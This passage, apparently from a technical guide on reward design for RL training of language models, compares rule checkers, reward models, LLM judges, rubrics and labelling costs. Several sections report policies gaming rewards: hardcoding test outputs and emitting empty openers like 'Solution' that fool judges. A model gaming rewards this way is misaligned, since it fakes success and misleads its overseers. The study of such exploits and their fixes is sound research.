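The rule compares text instead of values, so 0.5 doesn't match 1/2. Its pattern stops at the first closing brace, so it extracts `\frac{1` from `\boxed{\frac{1}{2}}` and scores a correct answer as zero. If a dataset row has an empty reference answer, every response without a box gets full marks.

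Other examples in the same documentation have similar problems. One rewards responses that put their reasoning and answer in separate pairs of tags. Its pattern doesn't match across line breaks, so a response whose reasoning runs to a second line gets no reward, while two empty pairs of tags get the full reward. Another example has separate reward functions for math and coding problems. The dataset labels the coding problems "code", but the coding function checks for "coding", so it never scores anything. Every response to a coding prompt therefore gets the same reward, which provides no training signal for GRPO.

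TRL lets a reward function log extra columns, so a user can print each extracted answer next to its reference. Reading a few dozen of these rows would reveal most parsing errors.

### Why DeepSeek and Tülu 3 relied on rules

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a reasoning model it describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), with rule-based rewards. The reward was the equally weighted sum of an accuracy term and a format term. A rule checked mathematics answers, and a compiler ran code on test cases. During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

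DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for reasoning because it had seen policies exploit them in large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining them takes a lot of computation and complicates the pipeline. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 512 responses each, so the policy would have had over five million chances to exploit a flaw in such a model.

The later R1 model also had to handle writing and general questions, and DeepSeek did train reward models for these. To label helpfulness, DeepSeek used its language model DeepSeek-V3 as a judge. The model compared each pair of responses four times, in random order, and DeepSeek kept the 66,000 pairs with a clear average difference. In the final reinforcement learning stage, DeepSeek used preference rewards for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because training on them for longer could lead the policy to exploit them.

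*Tulu 3* tested whether adding a reward model's score to a rule-based reward improves training. The rule gave 10 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The researchers trained on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, with and without the added score, at six values of β. The rule alone did better on GSM8K, and adding the score made the average across other tests noisier. A likely reason is that the reward model scores equally correct answers differently, so the policy also learns from differences unrelated to correctness. The ablation covers only one task, and its result may depend on how large the reward model's scores were relative to the rule's 10.

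For the final Tülu 3 models, the researchers combined about 30,000 prompts from GSM8K, from a harder mathematics set and from instructions with checkable constraints. The 8-billion-parameter model improved from 84.3 to 87.6 on GSM8K, from 42.0 to 43.7 on the harder problems and from 81.1 to 82.4 on following instructions. Its average over all tests rose by only 0.4 points, and its safety score fell by 1.7.

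Rules and learned scores may work better together when they are used on different prompts. The 2026 survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* reports a study that used verifiable rewards for problems with a fixed answer and a judge with a checklist for open-ended questions. The mixture outperformed either kind of reward alone.

### When the checker is wrong

Rules make more mistakes on ordinary answers than people tend to think. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested math-verify, an open-source answer checker, on VerifyBench, a set of responses that people had marked as right or wrong. Math-verify was correct 67% of the time, compared with 94% for GPT-4o.

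Random errors of this kind slow training without sending it in the wrong direction. If a checker accepts a share $t$ of correct answers and a share $f$ of wrong ones, a correct answer earns $t-f$ more on average than a wrong one. With $t=0.6$ and $f=0.01$, the difference is still 0.59. This may be why better checkers bring only modest gains in training. In *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on an open model of that name, model-based checkers gave results 2.0% better on average than math-verify on science and mathematics tasks over 450 training steps.

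Systematic errors are more dangerous. If one kind of wrong answer always earns the full reward, the policy can learn to produce it. For example, if a coding problem has three tests, a program that just stores the three expected outputs earns the full reward. Adding more tests with varied inputs, and hiding them from the policy, makes this harder.

A correct final answer can also come from bad reasoning. *PRIME* (2026) therefore gives a reward only if the answer is right and a model-based verifier finds the derivation consistent with it. This penalises lucky guesses, but it brings back a learned judge that the policy could exploit.

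### Combining several terms

Small programs often add a format bonus and a length penalty to the correctness reward. Suppose correctness is worth 1, the right format is worth 0.2, and each token costs 0.01. Four responses to one prompt might score as follows:

| Response | Correctness | Format | Tokens | Length penalty | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.2 | 400 | −4 | −2.8 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 300 | −3 | −2.0 |
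| C | 0 | 0.2 | 200 | −2 | −1.8 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 100 | −1 | −1.0 |

The sum ranks the responses purely by length, and the highest-scoring one is wrong and badly formatted. GRPO would give the four responses advantages of −1.41, −0.16, 0.16 and 1.41, and so train the policy to write short wrong answers. *Decomposer* (2026) points out that terms that vary a lot can dominate a sum. Here correctness varies by 1 within the group and the length penalty by 3.

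Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, normalise each term within the group before adding them up:

$$A_i=\sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i}-\text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{std}(r_k)}$$

Here $r_{k,i}$ is term $k$ for response $i$, and $w_k$ is its weight. The method then normalises the results again over the whole batch, which doesn't change the order within a group. Before that last step, the example gives:

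| Response | Correctness | Format | Length | Total, equal weights | Total, weights 1, 0.2 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | −1.34 | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| B | 1 | −1 | −0.45 | −0.45 | 0.71 |
| C | −1 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 | −0.71 |
| D | −1 | −1 | 1.34 | −0.66 | −0.93 |

Response A now comes first. But with equal weights, C beats B, even though C is wrong and B is correct but badly formatted. Normalising has removed the factor of 0.2 that kept the format bonus small. Applying the weights after normalising puts B above C.

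A smaller length penalty would also fix this group. At 0.001 per token, the plain sums are 0.8, 0.7, 0 and −0.1. But the problem returns when all four responses are correct and well formatted, because they then differ only in length. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the sum, so the longest and shortest responses get advantages of −1.34 and 1.34 however small the penalty is. With separate normalisation and a length weight of 0.2, they get −0.27 and 0.27 before the batch step.

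Reward terms can also nearly cancel when summed. If a correct response earns 1 and loses 0.98 for length, while a wrong one scores 0 on both terms, the sums differ by only 0.02, but GRPO still turns them into advantages of 1 and −1. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) gives this as another reason to normalise terms separately. If a term is the same for the whole group, its standard deviation is zero, so programs add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

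In TRL, the setting `multi_objective_aggregation="normalize_then_sum"` selects this method, while the default adds the terms first.

#### What the experiments found

Liu, Dong and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, using a format reward of 0 or 1 and a correctness reward between −3 and 3. Over five runs, normalising the two rewards separately raised average accuracy from 30.2% with GRPO to 32.8%, and correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%. A version of GRPO that didn't divide by the standard deviation never learned the format. This may be because, without the division, the format reward's range of 1 stays small next to the correctness reward's range of 6.

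Normalising doesn't help when one term is much easier to earn than another. In a mathematics experiment, the same researchers rewarded correct answers and also responses of at most 4,000 tokens. A 1.5-billion-parameter model earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its correctness fell. With a 7-billion-parameter model, reducing the weight of the length reward to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference. Paying the length reward only when the answer was also correct worked better. The table shows the 7-billion model's results on AIME:

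| Who gets the length reward | Method | Accuracy | Responses over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (starting model) | – | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| Every short response | GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| Every short response | GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Short, correct responses | GRPO | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| Short, correct responses | GDPO | 57.7% | 12.3% |

AIME has few problems, but GDPO with the conditional reward was also more accurate than GRPO on the four other mathematics tests. The tradeoff is that more responses exceed the limit.

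A reward term that is easy to satisfy isn't always harmful. In a coding experiment, the researchers added a reward for programs that run without errors, which even a program that does nothing would earn. With GDPO, adding this term cut the share of faulty programs on the CodeContests problems from 13.2% to 2.5% and barely changed the pass rate. On TACO, another problem set, it lowered the pass rate from 48.4% to 45.1%.

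### Judges that write before they score

A language-model judge can give a single response a score, choose between two responses or compare an answer with a reference. PPO and GRPO need a number for each response, so a judge that only chooses between two responses needs another response to compare each one with. *Step 3.5 Flash* uses a fixed reference response for each prompt, and the reward is the judge's confidence that the new response is better.

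A generative reward model is a judge that writes out its reasoning before its verdict. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) built one called DeepSeek-GRM from Gemma 2, a 27-billion-parameter open model. DeepSeek-GRM writes the principles that matter for the prompt, then a critique of each response, then a score from 1 to 10 for each. A short function extracts the scores from the text.

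The researchers trained this judge using reinforcement learning with a rule-based reward of 1 if it gave the highest score to the best of several labelled responses, and −1 otherwise.

Because the judge samples its text, running it again can produce different principles and scores. Adding the scores from several runs gives finer distinctions. Two responses might both score 7 on the first run, which gives GRPO no training signal. If the next two runs give 8 and 7 to one response and 6 and 7 to the other, the totals are 22 and 20. The researchers also trained a separate reward model, built on the same base as the judge, to rate the critiques so the program could drop the worse half of the runs.

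The judge averaged 69.9 across four benchmarks with one run, 71.0 with 32 runs, and 72.8 with 32 runs and the filter. An ordinary reward model with the same base and compatible training data averaged 68.6. Without written principles, the judge averaged 67.5.

The ordinary reward model was still better at recognising correct answers, scoring 66.7 against 63.2 for the judge with all its extra runs. A judge can apparently write a fluent critique without checking the answer. The researchers left testing DeepSeek-GRM in reinforcement learning to future work, so these numbers don't show how well it works when a policy trains against it. *Step 3.5 Flash* reports training results for a similar idea. Adding a second model to evaluate the judge improved every benchmark by 0.5 to 3% over 200 steps.

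Some reward models can also use tools. They might run code, use a calculator or search for a fact, then add the result to their critique before scoring. Liu, Wang and colleagues find this work promising but note that efficiency remains a problem. The Skywork labels improved most when human labellers could search and check before choosing, which suggests that giving reward models tools could be worthwhile.

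### Rubrics

A rubric breaks the judge's task into a list of specific checks. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models write a rubric for each of about 40,000 medical and science questions, usually with a reference answer to work from. The rubrics average 7.5 items, each of which is essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid.

The simplest way to turn a rubric into a reward is to have the judge mark each item as met ($c_j=1$) or not ($c_j=0$) and take a weighted average:

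$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

One of their examples is a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis. The standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer is only about 150 in the first four hours, because correcting the acidosis too fast is dangerous. The rubric has two essential items, three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall. With the researchers' weights of 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 for these categories, the total is 5.3.

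Suppose one response recommends 150 units and explains the danger, but shows no calculation. It meets an essential item, an important item and the pitfall item, and scores 2.6/5.3 = 0.49. A second response applies the formula, uses the patient's data, comments on the severity and recommends the full 780 units. It meets one essential, one important and one optional item, and scores 2.0/5.3 = 0.38. The dangerous answer gets more than three-quarters of the safe answer's reward, because a weighted average lets minor items make up for a serious error.

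The alternative is to show the judge the whole rubric and ask for one overall score from 1 to 10. This worked best overall in the experiments, which trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO and used GPT-4o mini as the judge. The next table gives scores on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, after training on 3,500 other prompts from the same set:

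| What the judge saw besides the prompt and response | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |

Much of the improvement comes from the reference answer, which added 7.8 points by itself. Turning it into a rubric added another 4.2. A rubric written without a reference answer was about as useful as the reference answer alone.

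HealthBench is a favourable test for this method because it also uses rubrics, and because GPT-4o mini judged responses in both training and the final evaluation. A policy that had learned to produce responses this judge scores highly would therefore do well in both. GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, doesn't have this weakness. The rubric method's relative improvement over the plain 1-to-10 score was up to 7% on GPQA and up to 31% on HealthBench.

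Labelling the items by importance didn't help. Rubrics without the labels scored 38.8% on HealthBench, complete rubrics 37.2%, and rubrics with only the essential items 34.9%. A small program can therefore start with an unweighted list, as long as it is specific to the prompt, since one fixed list of general criteria for every prompt did worse. Rubrics also helped small judges most, which is useful for anyone who runs the judge on the same machine as the policy.

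### Phrases that fool a judge

Zhao, Liu and colleagues discovered a serious weakness in language-model judges when one of their training runs collapsed. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, received a question, a reference answer and the policy's response, and judged whether the response was correct. The policy learned to write only openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", in responses of fewer than 30 tokens, and the judge consistently accepted them.

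The researchers then tried ten such responses, including a blank space and single punctuation marks, on five sets of questions. None contains an answer, so a good judge should reject them all:

| Judge | Average accepted | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
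| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B trained to check answers | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| The same, with empty openings added to its training data | 0.1% | 2.9% |

These judges are all from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not apply to current models. The more lasting lesson is that a judge can be accurate on ordinary responses and still accept ones that contain no answer. Qwen2.5-72B was right 94% of the time on VerifyBench, yet it accepted a single colon as the answer to 91% of GSM8K problems. An exact-answer rule makes more mistakes on real answers but would always reject the colon.

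The most effective fix was to train Qwen2.5-7B to check answers, using 160,000 examples, which removed most of the problem. For the final version, Zhao, Liu and colleagues added 20,000 responses cut off after their first sentence and labelled as wrong. This judge agreed with people as well as GPT-4o did, so it hadn't simply become stricter. But the test used a fixed list of phrases, and a policy can try others during training. A search for phrases similar to the known ones found that GPT-4o accepted "mental process" for 16% of GSM8K problems.

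Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority of five votes was unreliable. It reduced the average for Qwen2.5-72B from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised it for Qwen2.5-7B from 12.6% to 40.4%.

Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt worked much better for mathematics, where the judge usually needs only the response and the reference answer. For Qwen2.5-72B, the rate fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH, a harder set. It fell from 51.4% to 4.9% on one set of general reasoning questions, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on the other. For general reasoning, the judge also often needs to see the question to understand the answer.

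A small program can also apply a rule before it calls the judge, giving zero to any response without a final answer in the expected place. This would reject every phrase on the list, but not a wrong answer with a persuasive phrase attached.

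## What each kind of reward costs, and when to choose it

A reward model trained on human comparisons is expensive to create but cheap to run. Writing the prompt for a paid language-model judge may take only an afternoon, but every response it scores adds to the bill. Rules and ready-made classifiers usually cost little to set up or run, so choosing them depends mainly on whether they measure the right thing.

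### What labels cost

Ziegler and colleagues used about 5,000 human choices for the descriptiveness task and 60,000 for summarisation. On the style tasks, policies trained with 10,000 or 20,000 choices did about as well as those trained with 5,000. Stiennon and colleagues reported collecting 64,832 comparisons of Reddit summaries, while the training data in Hugging Face's 2024 reproduction has 92,858.

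Most published prices for human preference labels are estimates. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023) multiplies three minutes of work by a wage of $15 an hour. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) applies Google Cloud's charge of $0.11 per 50 words to an average of 304 words. *HRLAIF* (2024) has three people label each pair. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) takes its price for human labels from a 2021 paper. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports actual spending, but for labelling single TikTok comments for hate speech.

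| Source | Price for people | Price for a language model |
|---|---|---|
| *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* | $0.75 | $0.05 |
| *RLAIF vs. RLHF* | $0.67 | $0.06 |
| *HRLAIF* | ¥6.3 per pair (about $0.88) | ¥0.32 for nine responses (about $0.04) |
| *Balancing the Budget* | $0.50 to $1.00 | $0.001 to $0.01 |
| *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* | $0.083 | $0.001 |

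The last row is low partly because a comment takes little time to read. At the wage in that study, $0.083 pays for about 25 seconds. Here is what the three datasets would cost at $0.67 for a person and $0.01 for a language model:

| Dataset | Choices | People | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptiveness, 2019 | 5,000 | $3,350 | $50 |
| Summarisation, 2019 | 60,000 | $40,200 | $600 |
| Summarisation, 2024 reproduction | 92,858 | $62,200 | $930 |

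The $0.67 is for a post and two summaries. It is probably too high for the short descriptiveness texts and too low for the 2019 summaries, which labellers compared four at a time.

Training on the labels costs far less than collecting them. *Balancing the Budget* reports fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 examples in about an hour, on a GPU that rents for $1.75 an hour. That is about $0.0002 per example. (The paper gives $0.00001, which doesn't match its own figures.) A 50-cent label therefore costs almost 3,000 times as much as training on it.

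Projects also pay for labels they never use. The labelling company used by Ziegler and colleagues mixed in test questions and discarded the work of people who did badly on them. On a short run, the discarded work can cost more than the labels that remain. Lambert describes a small commercial contract as costing about $500,000 for six weeks of weekly batches, with the early batches most likely to be discarded. Some contracts forbid the buyer from releasing the results openly.

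Better labels also cost more. When Stiennon and colleagues took the most common answer from three labellers, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%. They still usually collected one label per comparison so that the same labellers could cover more comparisons.

A chapter summary from the publisher Manning gives the rule of thumb that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, while synthetic data, such as labels from a language model, has little noise but a lot of bias. Collecting more labels averages out noise but not bias. In *HRLAIF*, GPT-3.5's basic labels were right on only 56% of mathematics prompts. A multi-stage method raised this to 80% and increased the average price per prompt from ¥0.32 to ¥0.35, so it can be worth spending a little more on the labeling method before buying more labels.

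### Forty hours of rating music

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, paid the labelling cost in person. *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation* describes three months, from November 2019 to January 2020, spent trying to make a small GPT-2 write better folk tunes with OpenAI's 2019 code. The tunes were in ABC notation, which writes music as text. Branwen played about ten seconds of each of two tunes, picked the better one, and could manage around 200 pairs before needing a break. The 7,429 ratings took more than 40 hours. (That total counts each tie twice.)

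Rating alternated with training for about 23 rounds, and by the end PPO could take a full day per round on two gaming GPUs. The policy kept collapsing into repeating a few notes. In a final blind test, Branwen preferred the trained model's tunes in 93 of 210 pairs, or 44% (the article gives 46%). A result slightly below half could be due to chance, but the test would almost certainly have detected a large improvement.

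Branwen's 7,429 ratings failed, although 5,000 were enough for OpenAI's style tasks. Branwen mostly suspects that there were too few ratings for the way the pairs were made. OpenAI's labellers chose among four short continuations of the same passage, so the options differed only in the part being judged, whereas Branwen compared unrelated tunes of up to 256 tokens. A four-way choice can also carry twice as much information as a choice between two.

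The automatic ratings may have hurt as well. Branwen's script marked tunes as losers if they wouldn't play or contained known repetitive patterns. This added about 18,000 ratings, 71% of the data, so the reward model may have used most of its capacity on syntax. OpenAI's penalty of −1 for a missing full stop also applied to nearly every tune in ABC notation until Branwen found the rule and removed it.

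One person did a single set of runs without searching systematically over settings, so this isn't good evidence that the method can't work for music. It does show that a project can require a lot of labelling before anyone knows whether the reward model has learned anything. Removing spaces from the training data required no ratings and improved the tunes immediately.

### Rerunning OpenAI's summarisation code

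A rerun of OpenAI's 2019 work needs no new labels, because OpenAI published its own. The computing is still expensive. Hugging Face's run took almost four days on a machine that costs $31.212 an hour:

$$96\ \text{hours}\times\$31.212\approx\$3{,}000$$

The GPUs were busy only about 30% of the time. If they had been fully busy, the same work would have taken about 29 hours and cost $900. No real program keeps GPUs fully busy, but better engineering could save some of the other $2,100.

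For someone starting without labels, buying 60,000 at $0.67 each would bring the total to about $43,200, of which computing is 7%. Computing makes up a larger share with larger models. Stiennon and colleagues needed about 320 GPU-days for reinforcement learning on their 6.7-billion-parameter model. At the same price per GPU, that comes to about $30,000, while their comparisons would cost $43,400.

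### Scoring a million responses

The second budget, which follows the 2024 reproduction, is for a 6.9-billion-parameter policy that generates one million 53-token responses to prompts padded to 512 tokens. The GPUs are A100s at $4.10 an hour, based on the price in *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (2024), and I assume they run at no more than 40% of their peak speed.

A network needs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads. One score from a reward model of the policy's size therefore takes

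$$2\times6.9\times10^{9}\times565\approx7.8\times10^{12}\ \text{operations}$$

A million scores take about 17 GPU-hours and cost an estimated $71. *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* gives an average inference cost equivalent to $134 per million, so the estimate is at least the right order of magnitude. DistilBERT has about 1% as many parameters and would cost around $1, but it accepts only 512 tokens, so it would have to score the summary without the full post.

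Suppose each call to the judge reads 700 tokens, including the instructions, and writes five. At the GPT-4o prices in the same paper, $2.50 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, a call costs $0.0018. If the judge first writes 300 tokens of reasoning, the call costs about $0.0048. The $0.001 labels in the table of prices came from OpenAI's batch service, which is cheaper but can take hours. That is too slow for PPO, which needs its scores before the next update.

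| Reward source | Cost before training | Each million responses | Four runs in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule that compares answers | Time to write and test it | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| Small ready-made classifier | None | $1 | $4 |
| Reward model, human labels | $62,200 | $71 | $62,500 |
| Reward model, judge's labels | $400 | $71 | $690 |
| Judge, score only | Time to write the prompt | $1,800 | $7,200 |
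| Judge, with reasoning | Time to write the prompt | $4,800 | $19,000 |

The fourth row is based on the assumption that the judge compares all 92,858 pairs twice, once in each order, which costs about $360. Training the reward model adds about $45. This approach becomes cheaper than calling the judge directly after roughly 230,000 responses, but the reward model can add its own errors to the judge's.

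Scoring with a reward model is a small part of the computation. PPO trains the policy and the critic on each response four times, and each training pass takes about as much computation as three forward passes, so training takes the equivalent of 24 forward passes. Sampling the response and recording its probabilities and values adds about four more, and the reward model adds one. On these assumptions, everything except scoring costs about $2,000, so a judge that returns only a score nearly doubles the bill. If each of the 1,953 batches also waits ten seconds for the judge, eight GPUs sit idle for over five hours, which adds about $180.

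If a rule takes two seconds to test each response on one processor core, testing a million responses takes 556 core-hours. Human rating is impractical at this scale. Branwen estimated that a million ratings, at two a minute and $10 an hour, would take 8,333 hours and cost over $83,000.

### Repairs and repeated runs

When the policy starts to write text that the reward source misjudges, a rule is the easiest source to fix. The developer edits the code and rescores old responses for free. A judge needs a new prompt, and rescoring 10,000 old responses with it costs about $18. A ready-made classifier needs new labels and more training, which removes the main advantage of using a ready-made one.

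A reward model needs fresh comparisons of the current policy's responses. In their online summarisation runs, Ziegler and colleagues retrained the reward model 19 times, and PPO paused whenever labelling fell behind a schedule that required three-quarters of the additional labels by the halfway point. A bug in any part could break the whole process, and bad labels sometimes entered training before the people responsible were identified. The researchers recommended collecting labels in separate batches instead. Even then, the buyer has to be ready to use them, because, as Lambert explains, labels that don't fit straight into a training pipeline often go stale.

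Repeated runs are easy to leave out of a budget. Comparing two reward sources at three values of β with four random seeds takes 24 runs. At $2,000 each, they cost $48,000 before scoring. Scoring adds about $1,700 with a reward model and $43,200 with the cheaper judge. Skipping the extra seeds is risky, as the two overoptimised runs in the 2024 reproduction showed.

Collecting labels during training makes running multiple seeds even more expensive, because each run produces different responses that need their own labels. Ziegler and colleagues found it expensive to repeat runs that involved people, and acknowledged that one apparent advantage of online collection might be largely noise. Running multiple seeds for the reward model is much cheaper. Stiennon and colleagues tried three to ten seeds for each model and kept the best, which is a minor expense at $45 a run.

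Whichever reward is used, finding out whether people like the result costs extra. An evaluation the size of Ziegler and colleagues', with three judgements on each of 1,024 examples, costs about $2,060 at $0.67 a judgement. A two-hour GPT-2 run on one V100 costs about $8, so it makes sense to find bugs with such runs before paying for human judgements.

### Choosing a source

If a program can check the goal, a rule is the best starting point because it needs few or no labels and takes almost no work to fix. A sentiment classifier is a good choice for learning PPO or testing a training loop, where a known reward that takes little compute matters more than the quality of the text.

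A published reward model or a language-model judge is usually the sensible first attempt for qualities that only a reader can assess. Lambert says that many new teams choose one of these to avoid collecting human data, and that in his reading of academic work, synthetic preference data performs about as well as human data. The choice between them depends largely on hardware and the number of responses. A judge behind an API takes no GPU memory, which suits a short run on a small machine, but a reward model is much cheaper over many runs.

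Human labels are worth buying when you want to please a group whose taste no existing model represents, as in Ziegler and colleagues' comparison with a sentiment classifier. If you have only a few hundred labels, they are better used to check a judge or a published reward model than to train a new one. The label counts below are rough guides, since the number needed depends on the task and on how similar the compared responses are.

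| Goal | Labels available | Hardware | Reward source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn PPO or test the code | None | One small GPU | Ready-made classifier |
| Correct answers, working code or a fixed format | Reference answers or tests, if needed | Any GPU, plus processor cores for running code | Rule |
| General helpfulness | A few hundred, for checking | Room for a second large model | Published reward model |
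| Quality that written criteria can describe, in a short run | A few hundred, for checking | Little spare GPU memory, but money for API calls | Judge, with a rubric for each prompt |
| The same quality, over many runs | Tens of thousands from a judge, some checked by people | Room for a second large model | Reward model trained on the judge's labels |
| A simple style, in short texts | About 5,000 human choices between similar responses | One GPU for a small model | Reward model trained on those choices |
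| The preferences of a particular group on a complex task | Tens of thousands of human choices, with money for more | Several large GPUs | Reward model, retrained on new batches |

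## How well reward scores predict human preferences

A reward score can differ from what people want for three reasons. Labellers may favour something other than the quality the designer intended, they may disagree with one another, and the reward model may predict their choices badly. Researchers usually measure these differences on a fixed set of responses before they train a policy on the score.

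### What labellers reward

OpenAI's 2019 summariser learned to copy because its labellers liked copied sentences. Ziegler and colleagues found that it copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of posts and 84% of articles. A baseline that just copied the first three sentences beat the summariser on 55% of posts and 60% of articles.

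Copying keeps a summary accurate. The researchers checked 30 of the policy's summaries from each dataset, and the source text supported every statement in 26 and 29 of them. For a model trained on human-written summaries, the counts were 8 and 19. But the researchers doubted that accuracy alone explained why labellers preferred copied sentences to human-written summaries. They suspected that some labellers looked mainly for copying because it is quick to check.

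Some of the 2019 labellers' preference for copying may have been sound judgement about poor reference summaries. Stiennon and colleagues, who trained their labellers more carefully, later saw the same preference on news articles. Their labellers rated the first three sentences of an article 6.23 out of 7 on average, and the reference summaries 5.54. The researchers reread the 20 comparisons, out of 143, where the gap was at least three points. In 13 of them the reference left out a key point, and in 10 it added information that wasn't in the article. The news sites had probably written these summaries for readers who had already seen the headline.

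Accuracy on held-out labels can't reveal a problem like this, because the test labels come from the same people following the same instructions. Someone who knows what the summaries are for has to read them. Ziegler and colleagues also suggest asking labellers to describe what is wrong with a summary or to correct it, since two people may accept each other's criticisms even when they prefer different summaries.

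### How often people agree

The next table compares agreement rates from three projects. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports the InstructGPT figure, which comes from labellers whom OpenAI had screened partly for agreement with its researchers. The last column rescales the rates for two-way and four-way choices so that 0% is guessing and 100% is full agreement.

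| Task | Pair | Agreement | Guessing | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, best of four (2019) | Two labellers | 38% | 25% | 17% |
| | Labeller and researcher | 44% | 25% | 25% |
| | Two researchers | 62% | 25% | 49% |
| Reddit summaries, best of four (2019) | Two labellers | 46% | 25% | 28% |
| | Labeller and researcher | 38% | 25% | 17% |
| | Two researchers | 61% | 25% | 48% |
| Reddit summaries, best of two (2020) | Two labellers | 72% | 50% | 44% |
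| | Labeller and researcher | 77% | 50% | 54% |
| | Two researchers | 73% | 50% | 46% |
| InstructGPT responses, best of two (2022) | Two labellers | 72.6% | 50% | 45% |

(The main text of the 2019 paper gives 38% and 46% as agreement between researchers and labellers. Its appendix, which the table follows, gives those figures for pairs of labellers.)

Researchers agreed with each other about as often in 2020 as in 2019, while labellers improved a great deal, so better instructions and feedback probably helped. Even the researchers disagreed on more than a quarter of pairs in 2020, but their agreement rose to about 95% when they discussed the comparisons.

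Labellers sometimes disagree because they have different priorities. In one Reddit post from the 2020 study, a bride was anxious about shopping for a dress without her mother. Four labellers chose a summary that covered more of the post but wrongly said she had doubts about trying on dresses, while three chose one that was accurate but missed the point of the post. Collecting more labels would measure that split more precisely, but it wouldn't settle whether accuracy or coverage should count for more.

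#### The best accuracy a model could reach

Disagreement puts a ceiling on accuracy, even for a perfect reward model that always gives the higher score to the response most people prefer. Suppose that two labellers, choosing independently, agree on 72% of pairs. If every pair is equally hard and each labeller makes the majority's choice with probability $q$, then

$$q^2+(1-q)^2=0.72\quad\Rightarrow\quad q\approx0.83$$

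and the perfect model matches a single label 83% of the time. Now suppose instead that 44% of pairs are obvious to everyone and the other 56% are toss-ups. Labellers still agree on 72% of pairs, but the perfect model now scores only 72%. Any other mix of easy and hard pairs gives a ceiling between those two figures. An accuracy of 70% could therefore be almost perfect or 13 points too low, and the agreement rate alone can't show which.

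The same arithmetic explains how a reward model can agree with labellers more often than they agree with each other. On summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter SFT model, Stiennon and colleagues' larger reward model matched a labeller's choice 70.8% of the time, while two labellers agreed 68.6% of the time. The model learned from many people's choices, which averages out individual quirks, so its higher agreement doesn't make it a better judge than a person. A majority vote of several labellers matched a labeller's choice even more often, 74.4% of the time.

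Accuracy also depends on how similar the responses are. On pairs of summaries from the final 6.7-billion-parameter policy, labellers agreed with each other only 60.4% of the time, and the reward model agreed with them 62.3% of the time. A drop in accuracy after training may therefore mean the pairs have become harder to judge. Measuring human agreement on the same pairs helps distinguish this from a problem with the reward model.

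Noisy labels were still useful for training. When Stiennon and colleagues dropped labels given with low confidence, the reward model became less accurate. Dropping the labellers who agreed least with others didn't help either.

### What an average accuracy hides

The validation accuracies given earlier for Hugging Face's three reward models, from 62.8% at 1 billion parameters to 68.9% at 6.9 billion, are averages. Across batches of labels, the largest model's accuracy ranged from 63.4% to 77.1%, and the smallest model's ranged from 50.8%, about chance, to 77.1%. The training data included 47 pairings of summary sources, while the validation data included 241, so many of the validation pairs were of a kind the models hadn't trained on.

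Accuracy also varied with the confidence that labellers recorded. These are the results for the largest model:

| Confidence recorded | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79.5% | 71.8% | 67.4% | 58.9% | 58.1% | 65.5% | 70.4% | 76.5% |

Hugging Face treats a rating of 1 as very low confidence and has no explanation for the model's high accuracy at that rating. The explanation is probably the scale itself, which Stiennon and colleagues describe as measuring how confident labellers were that summary A was better than summary B, or the reverse. If 1 means certainty about one summary and 9 means certainty about the other, the model does best on pairs where labellers were sure, and only a little better than guessing where they were not.

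The researchers also compared the reward models' choices with GPT-3.5's. Agreement was about 40%, 73% and 77% for the three model sizes. Because 40% is below chance for a two-way choice, they conclude that the smallest model had learned preferences contrary to GPT-3.5's. That would be strange, since the larger models learned from the same comparisons and mostly agreed with GPT-3.5. If an evaluation error reversed the smallest model's answers, its true agreement would be about 60%, which fits the trend much better, but the paper contains no evidence for or against such an error.

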